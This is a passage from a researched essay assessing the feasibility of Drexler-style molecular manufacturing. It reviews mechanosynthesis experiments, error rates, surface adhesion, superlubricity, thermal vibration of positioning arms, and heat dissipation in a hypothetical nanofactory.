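The microscope can't directly identify an element, so the team had to infer what it had made. Its images matched simulated ones, and other likely structures would have looked different. *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene* (2026) provides another check, because researchers at the same company made the same carbon pairs on bare silicon by a different route, using electrons to strip the hydrogen from small gas molecules. The evidence is good for the simple pairs but somewhat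 weaker for the four-carbon chains, because one detail in the simulated image did not appear in the real one. Cowie and colleagues attribute this to the microscope's limited resolution.

### Changing the tool

The germanium tool was much less predictable on bare silicon. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, the company's researchers aimed it at the middle of a pair of silicon atoms with no hydrogen coat. It left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts, or about 54 percent, and in many of the others it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface.

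The calculated bond energies suggest why the outcome was so uncertain:

| Bond | Energy (electronvolts) |
|---|---|
| Carbon to germanium, in the tool | 5.21 |
| Carbon to silicon, at the terrace | 5.18 |
| Silicon to silicon, each of three | 2.2 to 2.6 |
| Carbon to carbon, in the redesigned tool | 5.49 |

The two bonds that hold the carbon pair are so close in strength that the calculation can't show which is stronger. Breaking all three silicon bonds at once would take 6.5 to 7.8 electronvolts, more than breaking either carbon bond. But if the silicon bonds break one after another, each takes far less energy to break than either carbon bond.

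The researchers wanted a tool that would reliably remove silicon, so they replaced the germanium atom with carbon to make the tool hold on more tightly. They also shortened the legs, which gave the molecule fewer ways to attach to the surface. The new tool never left its carbon behind. It removed silicon in all 63 trials at 4 degrees above absolute zero and all 100 at 77 degrees, the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

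This is probably the most direct test of the sticky fingers problem so far. Chemists deliberately made a finger stickier and got a different and far more consistent result. The researchers credit the exchange of a single atom, but they also changed the legs, so it's unclear how much each change contributed. Even with no failures in 100 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3 percent.

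The condition of the surface mattered as much as the tool. On the hydrogen-coated terrace, the original germanium tool apparently pulled out a silicon atom only once in 351 attempts. This supports part of what Smalley said in his last letter, that precise chemistry needs a carefully arranged group of surrounding atoms to steer it. The hydrogen coat and the two bare sites provide some of that arrangement, but in a vacuum and without anything resembling an enzyme.

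The bare terrace was also hard to build on. The hole left by a missing silicon atom kept switching between several shapes, even at 4 degrees. When the researchers removed atoms from two neighboring rows, the remaining atoms formed a new pair half a space away from the old positions. With the germanium tool, they could aim for a particular structure for only about five operations in a row. The redesigned tool let them remove about ten atoms in an L-shaped pattern.

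### What a thousand steps would take

The best of the four carbon steps had a success rate of 97 percent. That is very low for a machine that must build something in many steps, because mistakes accumulate, though it would be excellent for most chemists. At that rate, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake is 0.97¹⁰⁰⁰, or about six in 100 trillion. To have an even chance of completing them all, the machine could fail only about once in 1,400 steps.

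A machine that built the 20-million-atom assembler from *Nanosystems* two atoms at a time would need 10 million steps. To have an even chance of making a flawless copy, it could fail only about once in 14 million steps. Drexler wrote in 2003 that suitable reactions would be as reliable as switching operations in a computer. The CBN experiments come nowhere near the reliability needed, and a few hundred trials would be too few to detect it even if they did.

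Correcting mistakes would make a long series of steps much more likely to succeed. If the machine inspected every step and could always undo a failure and try again, two tries at 97 percent each would leave only 0.09 percent of steps wrong. The chance of completing 1,000 steps would rise from practically nothing to 41 percent, and a third try would raise it to 97 percent.

The inverted microscope is well suited to catching errors, because researchers can use a fresh molecule to inspect the site after every operation. In one case they noticed a stray silicon atom on the terrace and removed it with another tool. But they have not reported a way to repair misplaced carbon, and they don't yet know what causes the one unwanted carbon structure that kept appearing in the final step. A real machine might tolerate some flaws, but probably not enough to make 97 percent acceptable.

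### Cold, vacuum and one company

All these experiments took place in a vacuum of less than a trillionth of atmospheric pressure. Drexler's factory would also have a vacuum inside, so this isn't an objection to it. The cold is a more serious limit. The results at 77 kelvin suggest that silicon removal doesn't require the most extreme cold, and Sugimoto's swaps show that atoms can be placed mechanically at room temperature. But the carbon transfers took place only at about 4 kelvin, and nobody has reported using these molecular tools at room temperature, where both the tool and the workpiece would vibrate much more.

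The structures are also tiny. The most carbon atoms that Cowie and colleagues report in one pattern is eighteen, arranged in separate pairs. The longest continuous piece has four atoms. Building a block of diamond would require branches and rings in three dimensions, with each new atom bonded to several others. The company has shown that it can add carbon to carbon, which is a necessary start, but not that it can build the diamond lattice.

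Everyone on these papers worked for CBN, including Freitas and Merkle, who have argued for assemblers for decades. The company has filed patents and wants to sell the technology, and it keeps the data behind *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* private as intellectual property. The Canadian government paid for part of the work. None of this makes the results wrong, and the papers report the number of failures as well as successes. But it does make independent replication very valuable, and none appears to have been published.

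There is little comment from outside the company, apart from news coverage such as Posch (2026), *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM*. The fullest assessment, Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, is fairly careful, even though it comes from a cryonics newsletter whose readers hope that molecular machines will one day repair frozen patients. It concludes that fat and sticky fingers have turned out to be "design problems rather than fundamental prohibitions" in these limited systems, and notes that the set of reactions is still small.

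Smalley's "very, very short list" now includes removing hydrogen from silicon, removing silicon, placing a carbon pair on silicon and joining one carbon pair to another, all with tools of known structure. These results refute the claim that a machine can never place a molecule and let go of it, but they are still too few to build a diamond part. According to Biostasis, conference abstracts show the company is next trying to place carbon groups that still carry hydrogen. Some of these have two different ends, so the tool would have to control which way they point as well as where they go.

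The tools also need work, because CBN has shown that they can release a load but not yet that they can be reloaded. Each tool molecule in these experiments makes only one transfer, and the operators then move on to another that happened to land nearby. Drexler's factory would reload its tools and use them again.

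## Whether nanoscale parts would stick together or shake out of position

A nanofactory would contain shafts turning in sleeves, rods sliding in channels and arms holding still, and many of their surfaces would touch without bonding. Jones objected that even in a vacuum, such parts would attract each other and vibrate with heat. In Physics World he argued that the shaking would spoil the close fits engineers take for granted, and *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* adds that the parts might not keep their designed shapes.

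### Why small parts cling

An object that shrinks to a tenth of its width keeps a hundredth of its surface but only a thousandth of its weight, so forces between surfaces matter far more at small sizes. Freitas (1999) calculated in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* that a rigid ball one micron across would stick to a diamond plate in a vacuum with a force of about 180 nanonewtons (billionths of a newton). If the ball is also diamond, that is about ten million times its weight. For a diamond ball one centimeter across, the same formula gives a force of only a tenth of the ball's weight, and ordinary surface roughness would remove most of that force.

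In dry conditions, parts stick together mainly because of the van der Waals force, which acts between all atoms, even those with no net charge and no spare bonds. Leite, Bueno and colleagues (2012), in *Theoretical Models for Surface Forces and Adhesion and Their Measurement*, trace most of this force to random movements of electrons. At any instant, an atom's electrons lie slightly to one side, making that side negative and the other positive. This displaces the electrons of a neighboring atom, so the two atoms attract each other. The net van der Waals force between any two solids in a vacuum is attractive, so no choice of material eliminates it.

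The energy of attraction between two atoms falls with the sixth power of the distance between them. Adding up all the pairs across two flat faces gives an energy per unit area, W, that falls only with the square of the gap, D:

W = A/(12πD²)

A is the Hamaker constant, which measures how strongly the two materials attract. Bergström (1997) calculated 2.96 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules for diamond in a vacuum, and Freitas used a slightly higher figure. For surfaces in contact, *Interaction of a Contact Resonance of Microspheres with Surface Acoustic Waves* (2013) gives 0.165 nanometers as a standard value of D for many materials. These numbers give a W of about 0.29 joules per square meter. Since kT at room temperature is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules, separating the surfaces takes about 70 kT per square nanometer of contact, or half the energy of a carbon-carbon bond.

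The gap is the least certain number in this calculation because it is about the size of an atom, while the formula treats the solids as smooth and continuous. Freitas used 0.4 nanometers for surfaces in close contact, which lowers the energy to about 12 kT per square nanometer. The gap can matter more than the material. In *Exploring the wettability of liquid iron on refractory oxides* (2025), zirconia has the highest Hamaker constant of the oxides compared but the weakest adhesion.

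Whether parts with a contact area of one square nanometer stay together depends on the choice of gap. If thermal motion makes about 10¹³ attempts a second to separate them, they would separate within a microsecond at 12 kT but would take billions of years at 70 kT. On either estimate, parts with a contact ten times as large would practically never separate on their own.

A machine can pull parts apart with more force than thermal motion does. Drexler designed a mechanical computer with sliding rods whose ends measure about one square nanometer, and he assumed a force of one nanonewton to move them back into place. Freitas estimated that separating two such ends would take only 0.07 nanonewtons. The formula above gives a larger force, about 0.25 nanonewtons at a gap of 0.4 nanometers and 3.5 nanonewtons at 0.165 nanometers. Drexler's one nanonewton is therefore ample at the wider gap but too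 little at the narrower one, and a designer would have to calculate atom by atom how close the ends come.

### Micromachines that seize up

Sticking is already a problem in micromachines, which have moving parts a few microns across, usually made of silicon. Some are successful, such as the sensors that trigger airbags, but as engineers make these devices smaller, many fail through a combination of friction and permanent sticking called "stiction". Jones thought Drexler's supporters took it on faith that their machines would avoid this.

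Water causes much of the sticking between small parts. Piotrowski, Cannara and colleagues explain that silicon grows a layer of oxide that attracts water, which forms bridges between nearby parts. Silicon micromachines therefore usually need special coatings. IFIMAC's *Hamaker Constants of van der Waals Materials under Clean-Interface Conditions* reports that measurements on clean surfaces in a vacuum agree with the theory of van der Waals forces. Letting in even a little humidity made adhesion much stronger, and drying the surfaces reversed the effect.

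A sealed nanofactory would have no such water bridges, so the failure of silicon micromachines in ordinary air is weak evidence against it. However, the van der Waals attraction between diamond surfaces is more than twice as strong in a vacuum as in water, according to Bergström's figures.

The surfaces would also need a coat of hydrogen or something similar. In *Atomic observation on diamond (001) surfaces with non-contact atomic force microscopy*, Zhang, Yasui and colleagues (2024) moved a silicon tip toward diamond at room temperature. Excluding the longer-range van der Waals force, the strongest attraction was 0.3 nanonewtons over hydrogen-coated diamond and 2.7 nanonewtons over bare diamond. The tip was forming chemical bonds with the bare surface, so two bare parts that touched might weld together.

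Micromachine designers have other remedies, such as putting dimples on a surface to reduce the area in contact. Freitas calculated that bumps ten nanometers high would cut the attraction on his micron-wide ball by about 98 percent. That would help with large parts, but not with a bearing that is itself only five nanometers across.

### Sliding at a constant distance

Many parts never have to separate. When a shaft turns in a sleeve, the gap and the area of contact stay the same, and the shaft's surface gains as much attraction ahead as it loses behind. Separating the surfaces would take 70 kT per square nanometer, but sliding doesn't require that energy. A sliding part still has to get past the bumps and hollows that the atoms make.

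Mismatching the surfaces makes it easier for them to slide past each other. If the bumps on one surface have the same spacing as the hollows on the other, they all drop in together and the parts lock. With different spacings, some atoms are climbing while others are descending, so the forces on them nearly cancel. Drexler used this in a 206-atom bearing, with a pattern that repeats six times around the shaft and another that repeats fourteen times around the sleeve. Freitas puts the barrier to turning for such mismatched surfaces at around a thousandth of kT, so heat alone would be enough to turn the shaft.

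Experiments have confirmed this principle, called structural superlubricity, on much larger surfaces. In *Observation of robust macroscale structural superlubricity*, Han, Peng and colleagues (2026) peeled off nearly perfect squares of graphite up to 0.2 millimeters wide and laid them on more graphite. In the contact they examined most closely, the two crystals were twisted by about 11 degrees and touched almost everywhere. They pressed on a square 0.1 millimeters wide with up to half a newton, roughly the weight of an egg. The friction was about five millionths of a newton, and it rose by only about two millionths of any added load. Making the contact area 100 times larger increased friction only about sixfold, as expected if most of the pushes cancel.

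This is good evidence that surfaces can attract each other over their whole area and still slide easily. Theory had predicted that stretching of the crystal would prevent easy sliding in graphite contacts wider than one or two microns, but these contacts were up to a hundred times wider.

The effect depends on keeping the surfaces mismatched. When Han and colleagues rotated a slider, it locked so firmly that their apparatus could not move it. *Persistent incommensurate amorphous/crystalline meta-interfaces enable engineering-grade superlubricity* (Wang, 2026) describes a way to avoid this by making one of the two surfaces from a disordered form of carbon, which has no repeating pattern and so cannot line up with a crystal at any angle. Patterned contacts of this kind ran for 100,000 cycles in humid air, though their friction coefficient was 0.008, thousands of times higher than in the graphite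 experiment. Drexler's bearing should not lock this way, because six bumps cannot match fourteen hollows at any shaft angle.

Soft materials and heavy loads can also cause locking. In *Nonuniform pressure helps structural superlubricity*, Gianetti, Ho and colleagues (2026) simulated a chain of atoms sliding over a rigid crystal. Under a light load, the chain kept its own spacing and slid easily. Above a certain load, its atoms settled into the hollows of the crystal and friction rose sharply. Friction was lower when the pressure fell to zero at the edges, as it does between curved surfaces. These results favor stiff parts under light loads, which is roughly what Drexler proposed.

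No commercial product yet uses structural superlubricity. *Directional commensurability stabilizes structural superlubricity in patterned mesoscale interfaces* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to roughness. Real surfaces meet at a few high points, where the pressure can damage them and end the effect. This matters less for a nanofactory than for a car engine, because the factory's surfaces are supposed to be clean and atomically exact. But graphite is an especially favorable material, because its flat sheets have no spare bonds on their faces. Han and colleagues also moved their sliders at ten millionths of a meter a second, about 100,000 times slower than the one meter a second in the scaling argument for the factory. Their experiment shows that clean parts need not jam, but not how much heat fast-moving parts would make.

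Van der Waals attraction is a law of nature, but it doesn't inevitably make parts stick together permanently. To prevent this, designers would have to keep sliding parts mismatched and coated, and give any part that has to separate either a small contact area or a drive strong enough to pull it free.

### How far heat moves a part

Thermal noise, the random motion that heat causes, affects an arm much as it would affect a weight on a spring. The spring's stiffness, kₛ, is the force needed to move the tip by a given distance. On average, heat gives the spring an energy of kT/2. Moving the tip by a distance x takes an energy of kₛx²/2, so the typical wander is

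σ = √(kT/kₛ)

A force of one nanonewton moves a tip with a stiffness of 10 newtons per meter by 0.1 nanometers. At room temperature, the tip wanders by about 0.02 nanometers, less than a seventh of the length of a carbon-carbon bond. An error of 0.1 nanometers requires an energy of about 12 kT. If the tip can wander along both sideways axes, the chance that it is at least that far off at a given moment is e⁻¹², or about six in a million.

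Zhang and colleagues give a sense of how much error is too much. The hydrogen atoms in each pair on their coated diamond were about 0.25 nanometers apart, so a tip aimed at one would be closer to the other if it strayed by more than about 0.12 nanometers in that direction. The chance of such errors is very sensitive to stiffness and temperature:

| Stiffness (newtons per meter) | Temperature | Typical wander (nanometers) | Chance of being 0.1 nanometers off |
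|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | room | 0.029 | 1 in 400 |
| 10 | room | 0.020 | 6 in a million |
| 20 | room | 0.014 | 3 in 100 billion |
| 10 | 77 kelvin | 0.010 | 4 in 10²¹ |

An arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per meter, doing a million operations a second with one chance of error in each, would be this far off about six times a second. With a stiffness of 20 newtons per meter, it would be this far off about once in eight hours. The experiments at CBN hardly tested this problem because they were done at 4 kelvin, where the same arm would move only an eighth as far out of position as at room temperature.

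Drexler's stubby arm is much stiffer because it is thick. By the ordinary formula for a beam fixed at one end, a diamond rod ten nanometers long and one nanometer thick has a sideways stiffness of about 0.25 newtons per meter, so thermal vibration would move its free end by 0.13 nanometers. Stiffness grows with the fourth power of thickness, so a rod of the same length but three nanometers thick would reach about 20 newtons per meter.

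The spring formula applies to every design, in a vacuum or out of it. A designer can still reduce the shaking by making an arm thicker, shorter or colder, and for a single arm that seems to be enough.

### The mountings shake too

Jones accepted Drexler's method of calculating thermal noise but objected that Drexler had applied it to only one piece of engineering, the tip of a positioning arm. Keeping that tip steady to within an atom's width is "clearly a necessary condition", he wrote, but not obviously a sufficient one. He pointed to simulations by Nanorex, which made software for designing molecular machines. The software held certain atoms at fixed points, whereas in a real machine the supports would wobble as much as the parts they carried.

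If an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per meter stands on an equally flexible mounting, the spring formula gives a combined stiffness of only 5. The chance of a 0.1-nanometer error then rises from six in a million to one in 400. The designer would have to double the stiffness of both parts to restore the original error rate.

Freitas and Merkle had recognized the problem in 2004. They compared an arm that shakes too much to someone with Parkinson's disease trying to repair a wristwatch, and said designers must pay attention to everything connecting the tool tip to the workpiece. In their assembler, the outer shell has to serve as a steady base. They calculated that a pressure of three atmospheres would stretch its wall by only 0.002 nanometers, too little to affect where an atom goes.

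That figure is for steady pressure, though, not thermal vibration. Jones wanted simulations of fairly complex machines in which the mechanism and its mounting both vibrate. This is a reasonable request, because a machine with many joints can lose stiffness at any of them, but it isn't a reason to think that every mounting would be too flexible.

### Shapes that rearrange

Designers of molecular parts usually began with software that assumes a structure is stable if every atom has the right number of bonds and no bond is too distorted. Jones doubted this assumption because the parts have strained bonds and a lot of surface. Surface reconstruction, the shifting of surface atoms that Moriarty had raised, could therefore affect finished parts as well as half-built ones. Jones noted that the stable form of some small diamond clusters has a coat of graphite-like carbon. A gear tooth that changed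 in this way would lose its intended shape.

On simple surfaces, calculations can predict how the atoms rearrange. Zhang and colleagues found that the surface atoms on one common face of diamond had paired up in rows, with or without a hydrogen coat, as quantum-mechanical calculations predicted. The predicted distance between paired hydrogens was 0.247 nanometers, and the measured distance was 0.245. But the team also calculated that on the bare surface, the distance between two paired carbon atoms grew from 0.139 to 0.155 nanometers as the tip approached, whereas the coated surface hardly changed. A designer can allow for the pairing in advance, but would have a harder time with a surface that changes whenever another part comes near.

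A carbon structure can be strained and still be stable. Drexler and Merkle designed a bearing of 2,808 atoms by bending a sheet of diamond-like material into a ring. According to Freitas, this stores about 38 zeptojoules (10⁻²¹ joules) of strain energy per atom, about nine times kT. Each carbon atom in the 60-atom fullerene that Smalley helped discover has nearly twice as much, yet the molecule is stable enough for chemists to store. However, fullerenes are closed cages without edges, and Freitas acknowledged that nobody yet knew how small a strained bearing could be and remain stable.

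A part also doesn't need to have the most stable shape. Diamond is less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure, but it lasts because its atoms would have to cross a high energy barrier to rearrange. Suppose a rearrangement has a barrier of 1.2 electronvolts, and thermal vibration gives the atoms 10¹³ chances a second to cross it. At a given site, the rearrangement would happen once every five or six months at room temperature, but about every two minutes at 400 kelvin (127 °C). A part that is safe in a cool machine could fail quickly in a hot one, which is why Jones linked this problem to friction.

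When a reader asked whether this meant a maximum number of atoms in a part, Jones replied that he expected limits on shapes that depart from simple compact clusters. Another reader suggested that a graphite-like coat might help, partly by changing the friction. The graphite experiments make this more plausible than it probably seemed in 2005, provided the coat forms where the designer wants it.

Reconstruction seems the most restrictive of these problems. An engineer can thicken an arm that shakes too much, but can't use a shape whose atoms quickly rearrange. An unknown number of other shapes would last.

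### Gears and pumps in simulation

Since nobody could build the proposed parts, researchers simulated some of them on computers. The results that Freitas collected were mixed. William Goddard and colleagues at Caltech simulated a planetary gear that Drexler and Merkle had designed. It had 3,557 atoms and twelve moving parts in a cylinder about four nanometers across. The gear worked at its intended speeds, below a billion turns a second. Starting from room temperature, it took a few cycles to engage and then ran steadily at about 400 kelvin. At around 100 billion turns a second it became unstable, though it did not destroy itself.

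The outer ring wobbled violently in one animation because it was thin. Freitas answered that in a real machine the ring would be part of a larger wall that held it firmly, and that the wobbling appeared only at unrealistic speeds. His point about speed is fair, but the wall is the kind of mounting Jones had in mind, and a test would need to include the wall's own vibration. Drexler and Merkle's second version of the gear was more stable, though it still slipped too much at the highest speeds.

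A pump for neon atoms did less well. Goddard reported that it could move the gas but its rotor deformed and could become unstable at both low and high speeds. Merkle conceded that it used a lot of energy. As of 1999, a design for a conveyor belt had received no further computer analysis.

These simulations used simplified rules for the forces between atoms, not a full quantum-mechanical treatment. Some researchers thought such rules exaggerate how quickly energy spreads through a part, so real parts might be steadier. To test for reconstruction, Jones wanted quantum calculations of whether particular parts are stable, and simulations in which atoms can break and form bonds. A simulation that keeps bonds fixed can't show whether a gear would hold its shape if its bonds could change.

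Goddard thought the best molecular gear might look nothing like an ordinary one. He suggested V-shaped teeth running in V-shaped notches to keep the gear from slipping sideways. This design would make no sense in a large machine because nobody could get the gear into its housing, but at the molecular scale, a machine might build the housing around the gear and add the last piece afterwards.

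## Whether the heat could be removed

The gear that Goddard's group simulated settled at about 400 kelvin while it ran. A nanofactory would contain an enormous number of moving parts, each turning some of the energy that drives it into heat. In *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, Jones argued that this heat could be a serious problem because the factory would have very large internal surfaces and run at very high power for its size, so even low friction might cause intense local heating. Heat would also make the other problems worse, since arms shake more and atoms rearrange more often when they are hot.

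A reader of the Foresight Institute's website, rcarlberg, raised a similar worry about assembly in *What About Waste Heat?*. The reader wrote that moving parts into place and bonding them both release heat, and complained that Drexler's book gave the subject only "one dismissive mention". That complaint is wrong, because *Nanosystems* has a chapter on how molecular machines lose energy and further sections on cooling, losses in motors and computers, and the energy budget of a factory. It is harder to say whether the book's estimates are accurate.

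### A kilogram in an hour

Suppose that placing each carbon atom releases one electronvolt of heat, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so building a kilogram releases about 8 million joules. If this takes an hour, the factory gives off 2.2 kilowatts, about as much as an electric kettle. If it takes a minute, the factory gives off 130 kilowatts, and if it takes a second, 8 megawatts. Without cooling, 8 million joules would heat a kilogram of diamond by thousands of degrees.

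At this level of waste, heat limits how fast the factory can work but doesn't rule out the process. The speeds in Drexler's main claims were also fairly modest. One claim that Open Philanthropy lists is that a one-kilogram object could be assembled in under 10,000 seconds, or a little less than three hours. A factory that took the full 10,000 seconds and wasted one electronvolt per atom would give off 800 watts of heat.

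The actual waste per atom could be much lower or much higher:

| Assumption | Heat per kilogram of product | Heat output at a kilogram an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly reversible chemistry | 0.1 megajoules | 28 watts |
| Example factory in *Nanosystems* | about 5 megajoules | 1.3 kilowatts |
| One electronvolt per atom | 8 megajoules | 2.2 kilowatts |
| Irreversible chemistry | 100 megajoules | 28 kilowatts |
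| Phoenix's primitive nanofactory | 500 megajoules | 140 kilowatts |

The first, second and fourth rows are based on Drexler's figures, as Freitas reports them. In the example factory, hydrocarbons react with oxygen, releasing 17 megajoules per kilogram of product. About 1.7 megajoules of this must leave as heat because the atoms end up in a more orderly arrangement. The mills, sorting wheels and computers waste another 3 megajoules, and the remaining 12 or so come out as useful energy. At a kilogram an hour, the factory would supply more than 3 kilowatts of power and give off 1.3 kilowatts of heat.

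The estimate in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* is a hundred times higher. Phoenix allowed about 25 electronvolts per atom for friction, 6 for chemistry and 6 for computing, then raised the total to about 62 to be cautious. His factory uses a jointed arm that makes a large, complicated movement for every atom, whereas Drexler's mills repeat one simple movement. He warned that nobody could reliably estimate the friction inside the arm without a detailed design.

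### Energy from forming bonds

The 3 megajoules that Drexler's machinery wastes is only about 0.4 electronvolts per carbon atom. Forming the bonds in diamond releases about 7 electronvolts per atom. Breaking bonds in the raw material uses some of that energy, but to waste so little, the factory would still have to recover most of the rest.

Phoenix explained how the machinery might recover energy released when a bond forms. As the bond forms, it pulls the tool toward the workpiece. If the arm is stiff enough, the tool moves in smoothly and the pull helps to drive the machinery. If the arm is too flexible, the tool snaps into place and the energy ends up as random vibration. The Morse potential, a standard model of the carbon-carbon bond, implies that preventing the snap takes a stiffness of roughly 50 newtons per meter. A thick diamond arm can easily be that stiff along its length, but the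 tool could still snap into place if it is flexible itself or if there is a flexible joint anywhere between it and the workpiece.

The CBN experiments did not include this kind of recovery. Removing one hydrogen atom released about 2 electronvolts, roughly five times what Drexler's example allows for placing a carbon atom.

Advocates of molecular manufacturing have acknowledged the problem. In 1999 Freitas reported Merkle's view that essentially all proposals at the time wasted a lot of energy. Freitas and Merkle later assumed that their own assembler would waste a full bond's worth of energy for every bond it made, and described its energy efficiency as "very low". An early factory therefore seems more likely to release about 100 megajoules per kilogram than 5. That would be too much heat for a desktop machine, but if the factory took ten hours to make each kilogram, it would release only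 2.8 kilowatts.

Joining the finished blocks would add to the total. Freitas gives a worst case of about 9 megajoules per kilogram for assembling a large object from one-nanometer cubes, and says that recovering most of the energy could cut this to 0.5 to 1 megajoule per kilogram.

### Friction between moving parts

Jones wondered whether "friction" was a useful idea for parts so small. The rate at which energy passes from the intended motion into the random vibrations that make up heat is what matters. If chemical bonds were perfect springs, different vibrations would pass through each other without exchanging energy. Real bonds stop behaving like perfect springs when they stretch far enough, and energy then spreads among the vibrations.

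Jones accepted that clean diamond surfaces have very low friction by everyday standards, especially if their crystal patterns don't match. But he wrote that simulations showed Drexler's friction estimates in *Nanosystems* to be "much too low" where the two could be compared directly. His example was a 1992 simulation of sliding diamond surfaces by Judith Harrison and colleagues. Jones didn't say how large the gap was, and if the simulated surfaces matched, the comparison would overstate the friction in a bearing with deliberately mismatched surfaces. Still, his criticism is a good reason to check Drexler's estimates before relying on them.

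*Evaluating the Friction of Rotary Joints in Molecular Machines* (Hogg, Moses and Allis, 2017) presents a faster way to make such checks. Drag can be measured by simulating a spinning part and watching it slow down, but a good bearing slows so gradually that the simulation can take too long. The paper instead calculates drag from the size of the fluctuations in the rotor's speed. Random kicks from surrounding atoms cause both the drag and the fluctuations, and the fluctuations show up in a short simulation.

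They tested the method on a carbon nanotube turning inside a slightly wider one at 300 kelvin. Directly watching the inner tube slow down for a nanosecond suggested that it lost its spin at a rate of 0.40 per nanosecond, with an uncertainty of 0.3. After only a tenth of a nanosecond, the new method gave 0.45, with an uncertainty of 0.2, while the direct method gave 1.5, with an uncertainty of 1.1.

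Hogg and colleagues then simulated a joint in which nothing slides. The rotor hangs in a stiff diamondoid housing by single carbon-carbon bonds, which can twist freely and so serve as axles. Its drag coefficient was 2 × 10⁻³⁵ kg m²/s, and the nested nanotubes had 120 times as much drag. The energy lost to this kind of drag is

E = kφ²/t

where k is the drag coefficient, φ is the angle turned in radians and t is the time taken. Turning the joint by one radian in ten nanoseconds would waste 2 × 10⁻²⁷ joules, or about half a millionth of kT at room temperature.

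Both figures come from simulations. Experimenters have made nested nanotubes, but the joint is still hypothetical. The nanotube model left out losses in the housing around the bearing, and the simulations held some atoms at fixed positions, the simplification Jones had criticized. Hogg and colleagues cite one related experiment, in which rotating a crowded bond in a molecule on a surface took 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, about 12 kT. That is an upper limit on the loss, because a well-designed machine could recover much of the energy.

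The nanotube result allows a rough check on Jones's worry about internal surfaces. At a sliding speed of one meter a second, the simulated drag produces about 350 watts of heat per square meter of contact. About a gram of Drexler's arms could place a kilogram of carbon in an hour. If that gram consisted of parts ten nanometers across, their total surface would be about 170 square meters. If all of it slid at one meter a second, the arms would give off 60 kilowatts. At a tenth of that speed they would give off 600 watts, because this heating grows with the square of the speed.

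The best way to reduce frictional heat is therefore to run the arms more slowly. Twice as many arms at half the speed produce the same output with half the frictional heat. If friction turned out to be 100 times higher than Drexler estimated, a designer could use 100 times as many arms at a hundredth of the speed and waste no more energy than before. Together the arms would weigh about 100 grams, which would still fit in a one-kilogram factory.

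This works only if drag decreases as speed decreases, as it does in the model that Hogg and colleagues used. In the graphite experiment by Han and colleagues, the friction on a square 0.1 millimeters wide was about five millionths of a newton. If that force stayed the same at one meter a second, the heating would be 500 watts per square meter, close to the nanotube figure. But if it stayed the same at low speeds too, slowing down would spread the heat over a longer time without reducing the energy wasted on each product. Measurements across a wide range of speeds would show whether constant friction or speed-dependent drag matters more.

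### The motor

Drexler's confidence about high power came from his design for an electrostatic motor, which works like a Van de Graaff generator in reverse, using moving charge to turn a rotor instead of using mechanical work to move charge. The rotor's electrodes pick up charge through electrical contact with materials that differ in how tightly they hold their electrons. Drexler calculated a power density of 10¹⁵ watts per cubic meter, or a million watts per cubic millimeter.

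Jones called the design ingenious but pointed out that *Nanosystems* gives only a broad outline of it and doesn't specify the materials. Metal surfaces might rearrange. If the contacts touched, they would probably stick, so electrons have to tunnel across a small gap. The tunneling current depends so strongly on the gap's width that the parts must hold very precise positions despite thermal noise.

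Phoenix had already suggested in 2003 that the motor could be made entirely of carbon and hydrogen, because graphite and diamond hold their electrons with different strengths (4.5 and 5.7 electronvolts). He expected it to reach half of Drexler's power density. The positioning problem may also be manageable. Tunneling current typically changes about tenfold for every 0.1 nanometers, so a shift of 0.02 nanometers would change it by roughly 60 percent, and rapid fluctuations of that size would tend to average out. A loosely mounted electrode that moved by 0.1 nanometers would be much harder to use. Nobody appears to have worked out the motor atom by atom and tested it, as Jones asked.

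Even a highly efficient motor would have to run well below its maximum power. Phoenix gives the motor's efficiency as more than 99 percent. By his figures, half a cubic millimeter of motors could handle the 200 kilowatts his factory needs, but a loss of 1 percent would release 2 kilowatts of heat in that volume. He avoided this by spreading motors throughout the factory. Each production module would need 8 nanowatts from a motor that could supply 500.

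If the motor didn't work, the claims about power density would lose much of their support, but the factory could use another drive. Phoenix describes a simpler device, also from *Nanosystems*, in which a voltage pulls two charged plates together. Rotating rods could also deliver power.

### The cost of forgetting

The computers that control the arms also produce heat when they erase information. A stored bit can be in either of two states, and erasing it resets it to a single state, whichever one it was in. The disorder the bit loses has to reappear in the surroundings as heat. The minimum, called the Landauer limit, is kT ln 2 per bit, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules (0.018 electronvolts) at room temperature.

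That is tiny for one bit, but it adds up in a factory. Phoenix estimated that placing an atom might take 400 bits of instructions. Erasing all of them at the Landauer limit would release about 7 electronvolts, as much as forming the atom's bonds does. A factory making a kilogram an hour would release 16 kilowatts of heat this way.

A designer can avoid most of this heat. Thousands of arms that make the same part can follow one copy of the instructions, and a mill that repeats one movement needs almost no instructions. The computer can also use reversible logic, which keeps enough information to run each step backward and so doesn't have to erase a bit at every step. The Landauer limit applies to erasing bits, so a reversible operation can in principle waste less energy than the limit.

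Drexler's sliding-rod computer would produce about 10¹² watts of heat per cubic meter when running at a billion cycles a second, according to Freitas. A cube one millimeter wide would give off a kilowatt. It would also carry out about 10¹⁹ instructions a second, far more than a small factory should need. Merkle suggested that nearly reversible operations could cut the energy per instruction at least a hundredfold, but the clock would have to run slower.

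Merkle, Freitas and Hogg (2018), in *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints*, proposed a computer made only of stiff links and rotating joints, with no sliding rods. It is simpler than earlier mechanical designs, which use clutch-like parts to store information. The low-friction joint that Hogg and colleagues simulated would suit such a machine. Turning one by a radian in ten nanoseconds would waste less than a millionth of the energy needed to erase a bit. As of 2018, nobody had built a working system like this.

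### Getting the heat out

A person gives off about 100 watts, or between one and two watts per kilogram. Drexler's one-kilogram factory would give off 1,300 watts, and Phoenix's 9.4-kilogram factory about 20,000 watts per kilogram. Bacteria come close to the latter figure. Freitas and Merkle estimate that *E. coli* uses 48 megajoules to make a kilogram of new cells, so a kilogram of bacteria that doubled in an hour would use about 13,000 watts, though some of that energy stays in the new cells. A large data-center processor draws about 700 watts through roughly 1.5 grams of silicon, which is more than 400,000 watts per kilogram.

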